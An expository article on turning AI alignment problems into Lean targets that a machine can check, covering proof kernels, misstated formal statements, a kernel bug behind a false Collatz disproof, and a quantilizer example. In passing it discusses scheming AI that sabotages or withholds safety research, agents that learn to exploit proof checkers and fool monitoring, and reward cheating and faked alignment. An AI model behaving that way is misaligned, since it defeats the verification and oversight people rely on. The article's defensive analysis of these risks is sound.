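# Stating Parts of the AI Alignment Problem So That a Machine Can Check the Answers

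## What a machine-checkable target is, and why some researchers want them early

AI alignment is the task of making AI systems do what people intend. A machine-checkable target is a problem stated so precisely that a program can decide whether a proposed solution meets it. Several groups of researchers try to put alignment subproblems, which are pieces of the task small enough to work on separately, into this form so that a computer can check a solution from any source, even an AI system that nobody fully trusts. Their targets include conjectures about circuits, theorems about debates between AI systems, and proofs that a program stays within set limits.

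Interest in such targets comes from a shortage of people who can judge results. The shortage is already severe in mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a large batch of results from an unreleased model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, counted 722 papers on 372 open problems. The typical result had taken the equivalent of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro use. Within days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs, and fourteen others had needed repairs. Specialists can spend months reading a single hard paper, so no community of them can keep up. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, expected new uses to follow "if and when" mathematicians understood the ideas in the work on all 372 problems.

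A computer can check a mathematical proof that no person has read, but alignment researchers mostly lack a check like this. Much of their work consists of arguments, for example that a training method will keep working on more capable systems, or that some scheme of oversight would catch a model that deceives its overseers. Other researchers judge these arguments by thinking about them, and they disagree. An automated alignment researcher, an AI system that does alignment research with little human help, could produce thousands of such arguments, but the same few people would have to judge them.

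Mistakes may also do more harm here than elsewhere. In his 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith compares an error in AI capabilities research with an error in a safety case, which is a developer's argument that a system will not cause a catastrophe. If a capabilities error makes a training run fail, the team can try again, but there may be no second try after an error in a safety case.

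### Three kinds of mechanical check

A program can confirm a piece of work in several ways. Three of them matter for alignment.

- A kernel accepts a proof. The solver writes the proof in a formal language, and the kernel, a small program, checks every step. Example: a proof that the sum of two even numbers is always even.
- A verifying program accepts a certificate, which is data supplied with a claim so that a simple program can confirm the claim. Example: the factors 83 and 97 show that 8,051 is not prime, and one multiplication confirms it.
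- A program scores a solution on a fixed task. Example: a lie detector for language models labels 940 of 1,000 test answers correctly.

These checks give very different amounts of assurance. The proof about even numbers covers infinitely many cases at once. The certificate covers one number, and its two factors can only show that the number is not prime, since a failed search for factors does not show that a number is prime. But the verifying program can be a few lines long, and nobody needs to know how the solver found the factors. Counterexamples, which are single cases that refute a general claim, often work this way. When the case is a finite object that a program can test, it serves as its own certificate. Leech and colleagues classed 78 of OpenAI's 372 results as counterexamples.

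A score gives the least assurance. The lie detector may do badly on the next thousand answers if they differ from the first thousand, and a solver who works hard to raise the score may find a way that doesn't improve lie detection. Someone must also decide which score counts as success, since 94% is enough for some purposes but too low for others. Yet researchers can score many things that nobody knows how to state as a theorem. Carlsmith lists several: how often a model cheats to obtain its training reward, flatters the user, or fakes agreement with the aims of its training. A developer can measure each of these today and try to reduce it.

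All three share a weakness. The program compares a solution with what somebody wrote down, which may differ from what that person meant. A formal statement is faithful if it matches its author's meaning, and no kernel tests for faithfulness.

### How Lean works

Most of the proof-based targets use Lean, which its developers describe as an open-source programming language and proof assistant. A proof assistant lets people write mathematics in a language with exact rules and have a computer check it. The mathematician Mitchell Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, calls Lean the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians and says the main reason to use it is Mathlib, a large shared library of definitions and theorems that Lean has already checked.

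Work begins with a statement. This one is about even numbers:

```lean
theorem even_add_even (a b : ℕ) (ha : Even a) (hb : Even b) :
    Even (a + b) := by
  sorry
```

The top line names the theorem, introduces two natural numbers `a` and `b`, and assumes that each is even, labeling these assumptions `ha` and `hb`. The middle line states the claim that `a + b` is even. The Lean keyword `sorry` at the bottom marks a proof still to be supplied. Lean will process this file and issue a warning, having checked only that the statement is well formed. The file is now a target that a person or an AI system can try to meet by replacing `sorry` with a proof.

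Here that takes one line, `exact ha.add hb`, which applies a fact from Mathlib to the two assumptions. Lean expands the line into a complete proof with every step explicit and passes it to the kernel. The kernel checks each step against the rules of Lean's logic and rejects the proof if any step breaks them. A proof that passes is a formal proof in the sense the mathematician Thomas Hales uses in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026), meaning that it has been checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic.

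To understand what the theorem means, a reader has to check the definitions but not the proof. Mathlib defines a number as even if it equals `r + r` for some `r`, and a reader can confirm in a minute that this matches the usual meaning. A theorem about a "safe" system would need the same check of its definition of "safe", which would take longer.

This arrangement puts nearly all the trust in the small kernel. As long as the kernel is sound and nothing tampers with what it reads, a false theorem will not get through, even if the proof comes from someone careless or dishonest, or from a language model that writes plausible nonsense. Kernels do have bugs. In *Riemann con leche*, Joachim Breitner (2026), who works on Lean, recounts a short spike of them in 2026, when AI models became very good at finding flaws in software. Some people also worried that an AI system might exploit such a flaw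 instead of producing a real proof. Breitner had not seen any system do so unless someone had asked it to. The standard precaution is to export the finished proof and run it through several checkers by different programmers, on the reasoning that the checkers are unlikely to share a mistake. An online collection now holds 36 of these checkers. Breitner also wrote one, `con-leche`, that comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem, given the usual axioms of set theory.

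Checking a proof is mechanical, but checking a very large one can take a lot of computing power. In 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the AI system Claude, produced a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and asked the mathematician Kevin Buzzard to look at it. Buzzard's own machine ran out of memory. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the code compiled only after Anthropic lent him a computer with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Checking the proof this way still takes far less effort than having people read 13 million lines.

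### The case for preparing early

Much of this debate uses terms from Carlsmith's essay, which sorts research by how people can evaluate it, regardless of how clever or abstract it is. In "number go up" research, the evaluator checks whether a clear quantitative measure improved. In "normal science", the questions are fuzzier, such as whether an experiment was good or a hypothesis fits the data, but experiments help settle them. Carlsmith counts mathematics and logic as normal science because people have strong, well-established methods for deciding whether a proof is right. In "conceptual research", neither experiments nor formal methods help much, so the evaluator can only think and argue. Philosophy and forecasts of the distant future are the standard examples. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but Carlsmith does not count it as conceptual research because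 physicists could check its mathematics and test its predictions.

Carlsmith is most hopeful about automating the parts of alignment research that people can evaluate through experiments, formal methods or both. He expects the most trouble with the conceptual part, where even human experts have a poor record of reaching agreement. He proposes automating the easier parts first and using the resulting automated labour to help with the rest.

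A question can move from one class to another. Carlsmith notes that some questions about deceptive AI systems began as pure argument and became open to experiment once models were capable enough to test. Stating a question formally can also change its class. Suppose a researcher believes that a certain oversight procedure always exposes a dishonest system. Arguing for this in prose is conceptual research. If the researcher can define the procedure, the system and the word "exposes" in Lean, then machines can search for a proof or disproof that the claim follows from those definitions, and Lean's kernel can check the result.

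Some researchers in alignment theory want machine-checkable targets early because of what they expect in the next few years. They forecast a period in which AI speeds up almost everything but isn't good enough at everything to replace people. AI systems in that period may do strategic and conceptual work badly, producing shallow text that pleases an evaluator in the short run. The researchers expect human experts to be short of time, with immediate dangers taking most of their attention. If an AI system offers a solution in a field that nobody has mapped, people may not understand it quickly enough to rely on it. The researchers therefore expect AI to help least with ambitious projects that nobody has yet systematized, that is, broken into pieces with clear conditions for success. A project systematized in advance could absorb as much machine labour as its backers can pay for. These researchers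 also think that a deliberate slowdown of AI would probably gain months or years, not decades, which is little time to start a theory from nothing.

The forecast could be wrong in two ways. If AI systems become good at conceptual work soon, they can write the targets themselves, and early human effort will have saved little. If present alignment methods keep working as systems grow more capable, the theory may not be needed. Early formalization is insurance against the case where present methods fail before AI systems become good at conceptual work, and its value depends on how likely one thinks that case is.

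Another reason to want machine-checkable targets does not depend on timing. Carlsmith discusses "scheming" systems, which pursue hidden aims of their own and might sabotage the safety research people ask them to do. Getting good research out of such a system probably requires strong methods for judging the output itself, since nobody can trust the system to act in good faith. A kernel is about as strong a method as anyone has, because its verdict does not depend on the prover's aims. However, it cannot detect work that a scheming system withholds. When a system returns no proof, the theorem may be false or too hard to prove, or the system may have found a proof and withheld it, and these cases look the same from outside.

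### The main doubt: definitions

Carlsmith's list of conceptual research includes "formalizing alignment-relevant concepts more clearly". Its examples include attempts to define agency, to define when one can defend a model against hidden backdoors, and to describe how a reasoner should treat mathematical claims it has not yet settled. So writing a machine-checkable target is itself the kind of work that people are worst at evaluating. A kernel can confirm that a theorem about agents follows from a definition of "agent", but not that the definition fits the systems people are worried about.

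This is a problem for the plan. Strong automated provers will transform theoretical work on AI safety if it has plenty of good definitions and mainly needs proofs. If good definitions are scarce, the provers will speed up a part of the work that wasn't holding it back. The examples on Carlsmith's list point more to a scarcity, since the purpose of those papers was to propose definitions.

A partial answer is that definitions and proofs help improve one another. A researcher who defines "honest system" and then finds a two-line proof that every system is honest learns that the definition is no good. Such discoveries used to take weeks. With a strong prover, a researcher could write ten candidate definitions in the morning and know by evening which of them make the intended theorem trivial and which make it false. But this rules out only definitions with formal flaws. A definition that is consistent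 and supports interesting theorems would pass every test even if it missed the danger entirely. A program also cannot certify that a definition includes everything important. People can usually confirm a gap once someone points it out, but they have nothing to check if they are told there are none.

There is still a case for starting early despite this doubt. In one way the doubt strengthens it, because definitions take a long time to develop and AI systems cannot yet be relied on to produce them. But it does change what early work should consist of, since spending months polishing proofs of existing theorems would now be a poor use of a theorist's time.

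### The provers have arrived

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Claude. In *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Andreas Maier (2026) reports that Alpöge released a four-page note and the source code, but no paper. The code ran to 17 million lines of Lean.

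A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two independent tools had confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly the Riemann hypothesis as stated in Mathlib, and several checkers, including Breitner's, had accepted the exported proof. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, the mathematician Michael Rubinstein reports a separate check with the same outcome. All 175,187 files compiled, the theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms, and a second kernel found no errors in the roughly 1.5 million declarations they depend on.

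Mathematicians know that the theorem is true but are still working out why. Rubinstein has been writing an explanation of the argument with the help of AI systems, and by 22 November the draft had reached 265 pages. It reduces the hypothesis to thirteen further claims in classical language but does not prove any of them outright, relying on the Lean code for that. This precedent is encouraging for someone who hopes to use untrusted AI labour on alignment, because the proof could be checked without anyone having to follow it.

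There are other examples. Anthropic's Claude took 11 days to write a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which completed a list of 100 formalization challenges that had been a benchmark for 20 years, according to Xena's *FLT* (2026). OpenAI's model found solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, that blow up in finite time, and it supplied a Lean proof. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026), Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues see little doubt that the result is correct, though they find the ordinary-language version mostly incomprehensible. Mathematicians outside the AI companies can now use this ability too. Taylor offers instructions with which any mathematician who subscribes to a leading AI model can verify their own papers in Lean.

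Avigad and colleagues argue that when nobody seriously doubts a theorem, a formal proof is worth only what people can go on to do with it, so millions of lines that nobody uses are worth little. How far this concern applies to alignment depends on the target. A proof that a particular controller never exceeds a speed limit is useful even if no one reads it, whereas an unread theorem about the nature of agency would be of little use to an engineer.

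The plan to prepare targets before strong provers exist is therefore out of date, at least in mathematics. Anyone with a precise alignment conjecture can give it to a prover now. Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that each of OpenAI's results cost between $100 and $1,000 in computing. The model solved 372 of about 4,000 major open problems, or about 9%. Mathematicians have paid far less attention to a typical conjecture in alignment theory than to those problems, so some of these conjectures may be easy. Researchers can still prepare targets before the crowded period that the forecast describes, or before AI systems become too capable for people to oversee by present methods.

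The Riemann certification took a day partly because the statement was already in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had examined it carefully. If Alpöge had needed to supply a new definition of the zeta function, which is central to the hypothesis, the checkers would have had to study that definition too before they could rely on their machines' results. Alignment has no comparable stock of statements that experts have agreed on, and even a prover that can settle the Riemann hypothesis cannot start on an alignment conjecture until someone has written it down.

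## Open mathematical problems written in Lean, and proofs of the wrong statement

Formal Conjectures, which Google DeepMind released in May 2025, is a public collection of mathematical problems written in Lean. Contributors write each open problem as a theorem that ends in `sorry`, and any person or AI system can try to prove it. Alignment researchers who want machine-checkable targets have no closer working precedent. The maintainers have also kept count of their mistakes, which gives some idea of how often experts misstate a problem.

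The project's paper, *Formal Conjectures* (2026), counts 7,559 statements as of autumn 2026. Of these, 1,642 are open problems and 2,923 are theorems that already have a proof in ordinary mathematical language. The other 2,994 are supporting statements, mostly small tests of definitions. Nearly half of the collection comes from the problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős, and another 1,800 come from an online encyclopedia of integer sequences.

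### How a statement enters the collection

A contributor writes the problem in English as a comment, puts the Lean version under it, and tags it by subject and status. If Mathlib lacks a definition the problem needs, the contributor adds it to a separate directory, which now has 251 files. Reviewers who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics then read the submission. People wrote the early entries by hand, but most contributors now use AI tools. Reviewers also use language models to compare the Lean with its source, and run AlphaProof, DeepMind's theorem prover, on submissions to look for mistakes.

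New definitions should come with proofs of small facts that ought to hold if the definition is right. For example, the file that defines the density of a set of natural numbers includes a proof about the density of the even numbers. These tests and basic facts make up 36% of the collection.

A problem that asks for an answer, such as "What is the smallest n with property P?", has two gaps to fill, one for the number and one for the proof that it is right. The contributor has to fix the type of the answer in advance. If the question is what 1/2 × 2 equals and the statement doesn't specify the type of number, a solver can answer with the natural number 0. Lean then treats the whole equation as being about natural numbers, where division rounds down, so 1/2 is 0 and the answer is correct. The rational number 1 is also correct. Even with the type fixed, Lean can accept an answer that merely restates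 the question.

AI systems have solved some of the open problems. AlphaProof Nexus, which combines a language model with AlphaProof, worked through the whole collection and settled several, including nine of Erdős's. The maintainers also fixed a random sample of 100 open statements to measure progress. Their first runs, on modest budgets, solved none. They have since moved 17 to the solved list. Of these, 13 have a formal proof, one follows from another new result, and three had already been answered in the literature.

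The statements have also been useful for results from elsewhere. When Alpöge announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in algebra, a formal proof of the existing Lean statement confirmed it. OpenAI's Lean theorem on the Navier–Stokes equations uses the collection's statement, changing only such things as imports and notation, so OpenAI didn't have to persuade anyone that its own wording of the problem was fair. The theorem covers two of the four alternatives in the official description of the million-dollar prize problem.

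### 291 misstated problems

The maintainers have corrected 291 misstatements.

| Kind of error | Corrected | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The Lean departs from a clear source | 140 | A contributor left out a hypothesis, which made the claim false |
| The contributor misjudged how Lean represents something | 103 | A condition on a polynomial's coefficients also covered the zeros above its degree |
| The source relies on an unspoken convention | 23 | The author meant the question only for large numbers |
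| The problem changed as people repeated it | 15 | "At most" dropped out between a 1968 paper and a 1969 one |
| The contributor misjudged Lean's syntax | 9 | A bracket in the wrong place |
| The source contains a mathematical error | 1 | The problem lacks an upper bound and is trivial as written |

So in 252 cases the source was fine and the mistake lay in the Lean. One of them was this definition, which should pick out the polynomials whose coefficients are all odd:

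```lean
-- first version
def Polynomial.HasOddCoeffs (f : Polynomial ℤ) : Prop :=
  ∀ i : ℕ, Odd (f.coeff i)

-- corrected version
def Polynomial.HasOddCoeffs (f : Polynomial ℤ) : Prop :=
  ∀ i ≤ f.natDegree, Odd (f.coeff i)
```

In Lean, a polynomial has a coefficient for every natural number, and the coefficients above its degree are zero. Zero is even, so no polynomial satisfies the first version. The code still compiled, and the name and comment were both correct.

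Provers find many of these errors. AlphaProof regularly tries to prove and to disprove statements across the collection, and when people check its successes, they find that most come from a misstatement. This works well because mathematicians have already tried these problems and know they are hard, so a quick proof is suspicious. A new conjecture about AI systems has no such history, so if a prover settles it in a minute, the conjecture may have been misstated or may just have been easy.

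Writing a problem in Lean sometimes leads to a correction of the original statement. Erdős Problem 978 is about whether a polynomial takes infinitely many values that are not divisible by any high power of a prime. Several attempts to write it in Lean showed that it needed extra conditions, which the published version now includes.

A fix count includes only errors that somebody noticed. To get a better estimate, the maintainers audited a frozen sample of 100 statements drawn from everything except the open problems, and found at least 14 that were unfaithful. Seven differed slightly in meaning from the originals but were still valid problems and at least as hard. Four were impossible to prove, and the remaining three were weaker than the intended claim. About half of the sample was tests, basic facts and textbook results, which are easier to state than research problems, so the rate for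 open problems could well be higher.

The three weak statements are the most worrying. People usually notice that a statement is false or too strong when a prover disproves it or fails to prove it. If a statement is too weak, the prover finds a proof that the kernel accepts, and nobody has an obvious reason to recheck the statement.

### Which check catches which failure

Lean's official manual gives a series of increasingly strict checks for a finished proof. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which may try to trick the user. It puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious group. Some failures have a mechanical remedy:

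- **An added axiom.** A Lean file can declare any claim to be an axiom and then build on it. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom behind a theorem, so a reader can see whether anything appears besides Lean's three standard ones. The list also exposes a `sorry` hidden in an earlier lemma.
- **A theorem that skipped the kernel.** Lean files can run programs while they compile, and such a program can insert a theorem that the kernel never checked. Replaying the stored proofs through the kernel catches this.
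- **A bug in the kernel.** A second checker catches it, if different programmers wrote that checker and it doesn't have a matching bug.

The remaining failures are in the statement, so the proof really does prove what is written.

- **A misleading definition.** The first version of `HasOddCoeffs` is an example. A file could equally define "prime" so that 1 counts as prime.
- **A type slip.** Yanahama and Sannai (2026), in *Lean Atlas*, give the example of an AI system that translates "3/2 = 1.5" and leaves out the type. Lean assumes natural numbers, and the claim becomes 3/2 = 1, which it can prove.
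- **A vacuous hypothesis.** If nothing satisfies a theorem's assumptions, the theorem is true whatever its conclusion. With the first version of `HasOddCoeffs`, one could prove that every polynomial with odd coefficients has 7 as a root.

Someone has to read the statement and its definitions to find these errors. A computer can help once a person knows what to check. For example, a proof that at least one object satisfies the assumptions rules out a vacuous hypothesis. But Lean doesn't require such a proof, and it can't determine which tests would matter to the author.

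Sonny's *What “Lean-Verified” Means, and What It Does Not* illustrates the division with seven tiny files, all of which build successfully. Five appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5. The list of axioms exposes two of the tricks, and a replay through the kernel exposes one. Three tricks that use definitions or types pass every automatic check, including one by a separate kernel, and only a reader catches them.

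### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

In July 2026 a bug in Lean's kernel let through an invalid disproof of the Collatz conjecture. According to the conjecture, repeatedly halving a number when it is even, and tripling it and adding one when it is odd, always leads to 1. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published the disproof, which was produced with AI help and contained no `sorry`. The official kernel accepted it, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, the main external checker.

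Leonardo de Moura's *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) explains what happened. Lean users can define new data types that take parameters. When one such type is nested inside another, the kernel builds an auxiliary type for its checks. The auxiliary type left out any parameter that the nested type's contents never mention, so the kernel didn't check it. An ill-formed expression used as such a parameter led to a contradiction, from which any theorem follows. Ordinary Lean code couldn't trigger the bug because an earlier stage rejects the ill-formed expression, so the file had to send its definition straight to the kernel.

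Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of `False` and reported it on 28 July. De Moura, who created Lean, and his colleagues pushed a fix an hour later. The release note, *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (The Lean Language Reference, 2026), warns that the exploit worked even with Comparator, the tool for the strictest check described in the manual.

Nanoda did check the position that the kernel skipped, but it had an unrelated bug, which its maintainers had fixed a week before the report about Lean's kernel. The disproof exploited both bugs, because the expression in the skipped position was one that the old version of nanoda accepted. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the nanoda bug report. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its programmer had copied that part of the kernel's design.

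Paulson and de Moura drew different lessons from this. Paulson (2026) wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. De Moura replied in effect that the method still works, since the false proof was accepted only because two programs had different bugs. An up-to-date version of nanoda would have rejected the file, which supports de Moura. But Paulson's point was about the record of such checkers, and one error that a checker would have caught if it had been up to date adds little to that record.

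Lean's developers responded by adding checkers. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes a command that checks a proof with the official kernel and four others. The four include Breitner's con-leche and a translation of it into the programming language Rust, which guards against a fault in Lean's own compiler.

Kernel bugs would matter more if developers trained AI systems against a proof checker. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that agents which must satisfy a checker in training will learn to exploit its flaws. A model that had learned to beat both the kernel and a company's monitoring systems could probably fool many people too. This apparently hasn't happened yet, since Breitner observes that AI agents have attacked Lean only when someone asked them to. After programmers fix a kernel bug, anybody can recheck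 the old proofs overnight, but a proof of a misstated theorem will still pass.

### Buzzard's four questions

In November 2026 Buzzard proposed four questions to ask before believing that a theorem "was checked in Lean", particularly if AI wrote the code. Does the Lean statement match the informal one? Does the code compile? Does it use only the stated axioms? Does a second kernel also accept the proof?

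Buzzard applied these tests to OpenAI's October release. According to his post on Xena, around 45% of the 722 papers came with some Lean code. In October, Leech and colleagues had noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. A month later, Buzzard found that people still hadn't run the tests systematically. He had no reason to expect failures, but some gaps were already visible. Of 290 theorems with Lean code, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never said that it did. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a 1960 problem in commutative algebra, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4, so the code does not confirm that claim.

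Whether the formal statement has the intended meaning is the hardest question to automate. Buzzard gives the example of a short Lean definition named `FermatsLastTheorem`, which requires aⁿ + bⁿ to differ from cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b and c and every exponent n from 3 upwards. That looks like Fermat's Last Theorem but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Someone who knows Lean will see the problem in seconds, but other statements take far longer to read. One proposed Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, rests on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. Buzzard hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked all those definitions carefully.

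He considers the existence of Axiom's proof by far the strongest evidence that its statement is right. Mathematicians already accept the classification. If the AI had defined one of the groups wrongly, the real group would probably be missing from the list, making the theorem false and impossible to prove. This evidence depends on knowing the correct theorem beforehand. For a new theorem about AI systems, a proof would be much weaker evidence that the definitions are right.

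Yanahama and Sannai's tool cuts down the reading by following the definitions that a theorem's statement depends on and ignoring whatever appears only in proofs, which the kernel has checked. For one classical theorem about Fourier series, this reduced 1,963 project-specific items to 5. For a project on the security of digital signatures, the reduction averaged only 27%, because most of that project consists of definitions. A formal theory of alignment would probably look more like the signature project.

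Even careful authors overstate their results. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* reports that the site used Buzzard's questions to check the 26 Lean files behind its own pages. Six kernels accepted all the files, but two files no longer compiled in the newest version of Lean, and thirteen statements on the pages went beyond what the files prove.

### How often AI systems get statements right

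If people can't read everything, AI systems could write the statements and compare them with the originals. Researchers have measured both abilities in 2026.

*SAGE* (Hirtz, Jafarrahmani and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that drafts a Lean statement and revises it using feedback from the compiler and from a model that compares the draft with the English. The table shows how often at least one of four attempts both compiled and kept the original meaning, for this system and for a model that other researchers had trained specifically for the task.

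| Problems | SAGE | Specialized model |
|---|---|---|
| 300 from the Omni-MATH collection | 73.3% | 42.0% |
| 175 from the International Mathematical Olympiad, never before written in Lean | 87.4% | 19.4% |

The Omni-MATH figures fall to 50.3% and 26.7% with a single attempt. An automated judge checked whether the meaning was preserved, so its mistakes affect these rates. SAGE ran on a fairly small model with 27 billion parameters, and frontier systems would probably do better. But contest problems use standard vocabulary that Mathlib mostly covers, while anyone who formalizes "deception" has to define the vocabulary first.

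Simpler AI pipelines also tended to guess the answer to a problem and write the guess into the statement. For example, "Find the largest n" would become "the largest n is 12", with no evidence for the 12. This happened in 70.9% of cases with the baseline method and 2.7% with SAGE.

Judging a statement is difficult too. For *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026), experts annotated 460 pairs of informal and Lean statements phrase by phrase and found defects in 296 of them. Eight AI models then tried to locate the defects, given the pairs and the surrounding definitions. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, found every defect in only 34.3% of the defective pairs, and in 4.5% of the pairs with two or more defects.

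Models were also too confident. In another test, the researchers withheld the informal context, which left 85 pairs with no definite verdict. The best model recognized this in only 28.2% of them and usually gave a verdict anyway.

Human experts also miss errors. One of the test items comes from ProofNet, an established set of formalized textbook exercises. The textbook's claim is meant to hold for vector spaces over the real or the complex numbers, but the Lean version covered only the complex ones. ProofNet had published that version as correct, and a later group of experts noticed the problem.

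### The Navier–Stokes proof and the written argument

OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes result as a long paper and a Lean proof. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue that the Lean proof doesn't confirm the paper, because the two proofs differ. They accept that the Lean code proves the theorem, and they don't claim that the written proof is wrong.

The paper starts with a simple example, the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ −1. A user gave ChatGPT a bad proof based on the factorization (x − 1)(x + 1)² and asked for a Lean version. ChatGPT found the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid Lean proof. The theorem is true and Lean has checked it, but the user's argument is still wrong.

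This can happen whenever an AI system has to revise its Lean code until the kernel accepts a proof. The kernel doesn't compare the proof with the original text, so the system can repair a mistake or switch to a different method. If the original argument is wrong, the system has to depart from it to succeed.

Bastounis and colleagues found two such differences in the Navier–Stokes code. One concerns an estimate for the solution of an equation on a torus. Write ‖F‖ₘ for the largest size that a function F or any of its derivatives up to order m reaches. The paper and the closest Lean theorem bound the solution N⁻¹F as follows:

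- Paper: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ C‖F‖ₘ₊₄
- Lean: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ K‖F‖ₘ₊₅

Here C and K are constants that may depend on m. The Lean version is weaker because it requires control of one more derivative of F. Both proofs use a finite sum of infinitely many terms, but the terms shrink like the inverse third power of the frequency in the paper and the inverse fourth power in Lean.

The other difference is in a bound on the effect of pressure, which the paper uses to show that two solutions must be identical. The paper's bound depends on one measure of the difference between the two solutions' velocities, while the Lean bound also depends on how steeply that difference varies in space. The two proofs reach their bounds by different methods, and the bounds are not easy to compare.

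Translating the Lean back into English would not settle the matter, because somebody would still have to compare the new text with the original. Bastounis and colleagues also argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than deciding whether any given program will eventually stop (the halting problem), which no algorithm can do. Because this result is about all possible texts, it doesn't prevent people or AI systems from checking a particular paper, although comparing just these two estimates took long and delicate work by hand.

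The final theorem is secure because the Lean code proves a statement from Formal Conjectures that other people can inspect. But a mathematician who wants to use the four-derivative estimate in another problem still has to check the paper's proof of it or settle for the five-derivative version in Lean.

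## Writing existing AI safety theory in Lean

Alignment theory already has some definitions and theorems, scattered through papers and forum posts. *Formalizing mathematical AI safety research in Lean*, a mathematician's 2026 funding request on the crowdfunding site Manifund, proposes writing some of them in Lean. The candidates include work by John Wentworth, who studies which concepts different minds are likely to share; Vanessa Kosoy, who is developing a mathematical theory of learning agents; and LawZero, a nonprofit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded. They also include older results from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley.

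For each piece of research, the project would publish:

1. a short article in ordinary mathematical language, with the definitions and claims but no proofs, plus notes on any departures from the source;
2. a Lean target file that follows the article, with `sorry` in place of the proofs;
3. sanity-check lemmas in the target file, which are small facts that should hold if the definitions are right;
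4. a solution file with the proofs filled in, mostly by AI;
5. a settings file for Comparator, a program that confirms that the solution proves what the target asked for.

The applicant would write the article and the target file without AI help. A reader could then trust a result after reading those two documents and running Comparator, without looking at any AI-written proof.

### A worked example: the quantilizer

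One MIRI result on the list is short enough to take through all these steps. An agent that always picks the action with the highest score can do great harm if the score is slightly wrong, because the top action may be a bizarre one the designer never considered. Jessica Taylor's quantilizer instead picks at random from the best-scoring fraction q of actions, measured by their probability under a trusted base distribution, such as the actions a careful person might take.

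The article would begin with the definition. Let γ(a) be the probability of action a under the base distribution and U(a) its score. Sort the actions from highest to lowest score, and go down the list until their probabilities add up to q. Each action included in full gets probability γ(a)/q. If the last action would take the total past q, it gets only the part of its probability needed to reach q, also divided by q. The remaining actions get zero. Call the new probabilities Q(a).

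**Theorem.** If the cost c(a) is never negative, then Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ γ(a)c(a).

**Proof.** Every action satisfies Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q, with equality above the line. Since c(a) is not negative, multiplying both sides by it gives Q(a)c(a) ≤ γ(a)c(a)/q. Summing over all actions gives the theorem.

MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced the result with q = 0.1, where the expected cost is at most 10 times that of the base distribution. With q = 0.01 and an expected cost of 0.001 under the base distribution, the expected cost is at most 0.1.

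A quantilizer can reach this bound. Suppose the highest-scoring action is a catastrophe with cost 1 and base probability 0.001, and every other action has cost 0. A maximizer always chooses the catastrophe, and a quantilizer with q = 0.01 chooses it one time in ten. At q = 0.001, the quantilizer always chooses it too.

The theorem fails if costs can be negative. If two equally likely actions have costs 1 and −1, the base distribution has an expected cost of 0. But if the action with cost 1 has the higher score, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 always picks it and has an expected cost of 1.

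A target file could look like this:

```lean
structure IsQuantilizer {A : Type*} [Fintype A]
    (γ U : A → ℝ) (q : ℝ) (Q : A → ℝ) : Prop where
  nonneg : ∀ a, 0 ≤ Q a
  total  : ∑ a, Q a = 1
  cap    : ∀ a, Q a ≤ γ a / q
  best   : ∀ a b, U a < U b → 0 < Q a → Q b = γ b / q

theorem cost_bound {A : Type*} [Fintype A]
    (γ U Q c : A → ℝ) (q : ℝ)
    (hQ : IsQuantilizer γ U q Q) (hc : ∀ a, 0 ≤ c a) :
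    ∑ a, Q a * c a ≤ (∑ a, γ a * c a) / q := by
  sorry

-- sanity check: a quantilizer always exists
theorem exists_quantilizer {A : Type*} [Fintype A]
    (γ U : A → ℝ) (q : ℝ) (hγ : ∀ a, 0 ≤ γ a)
    (hsum : ∑ a, γ a = 1) (hq : 0 < q) (hq' : q ≤ 1) :
    ∃ Q, IsQuantilizer γ U q Q := by
  sorry
```

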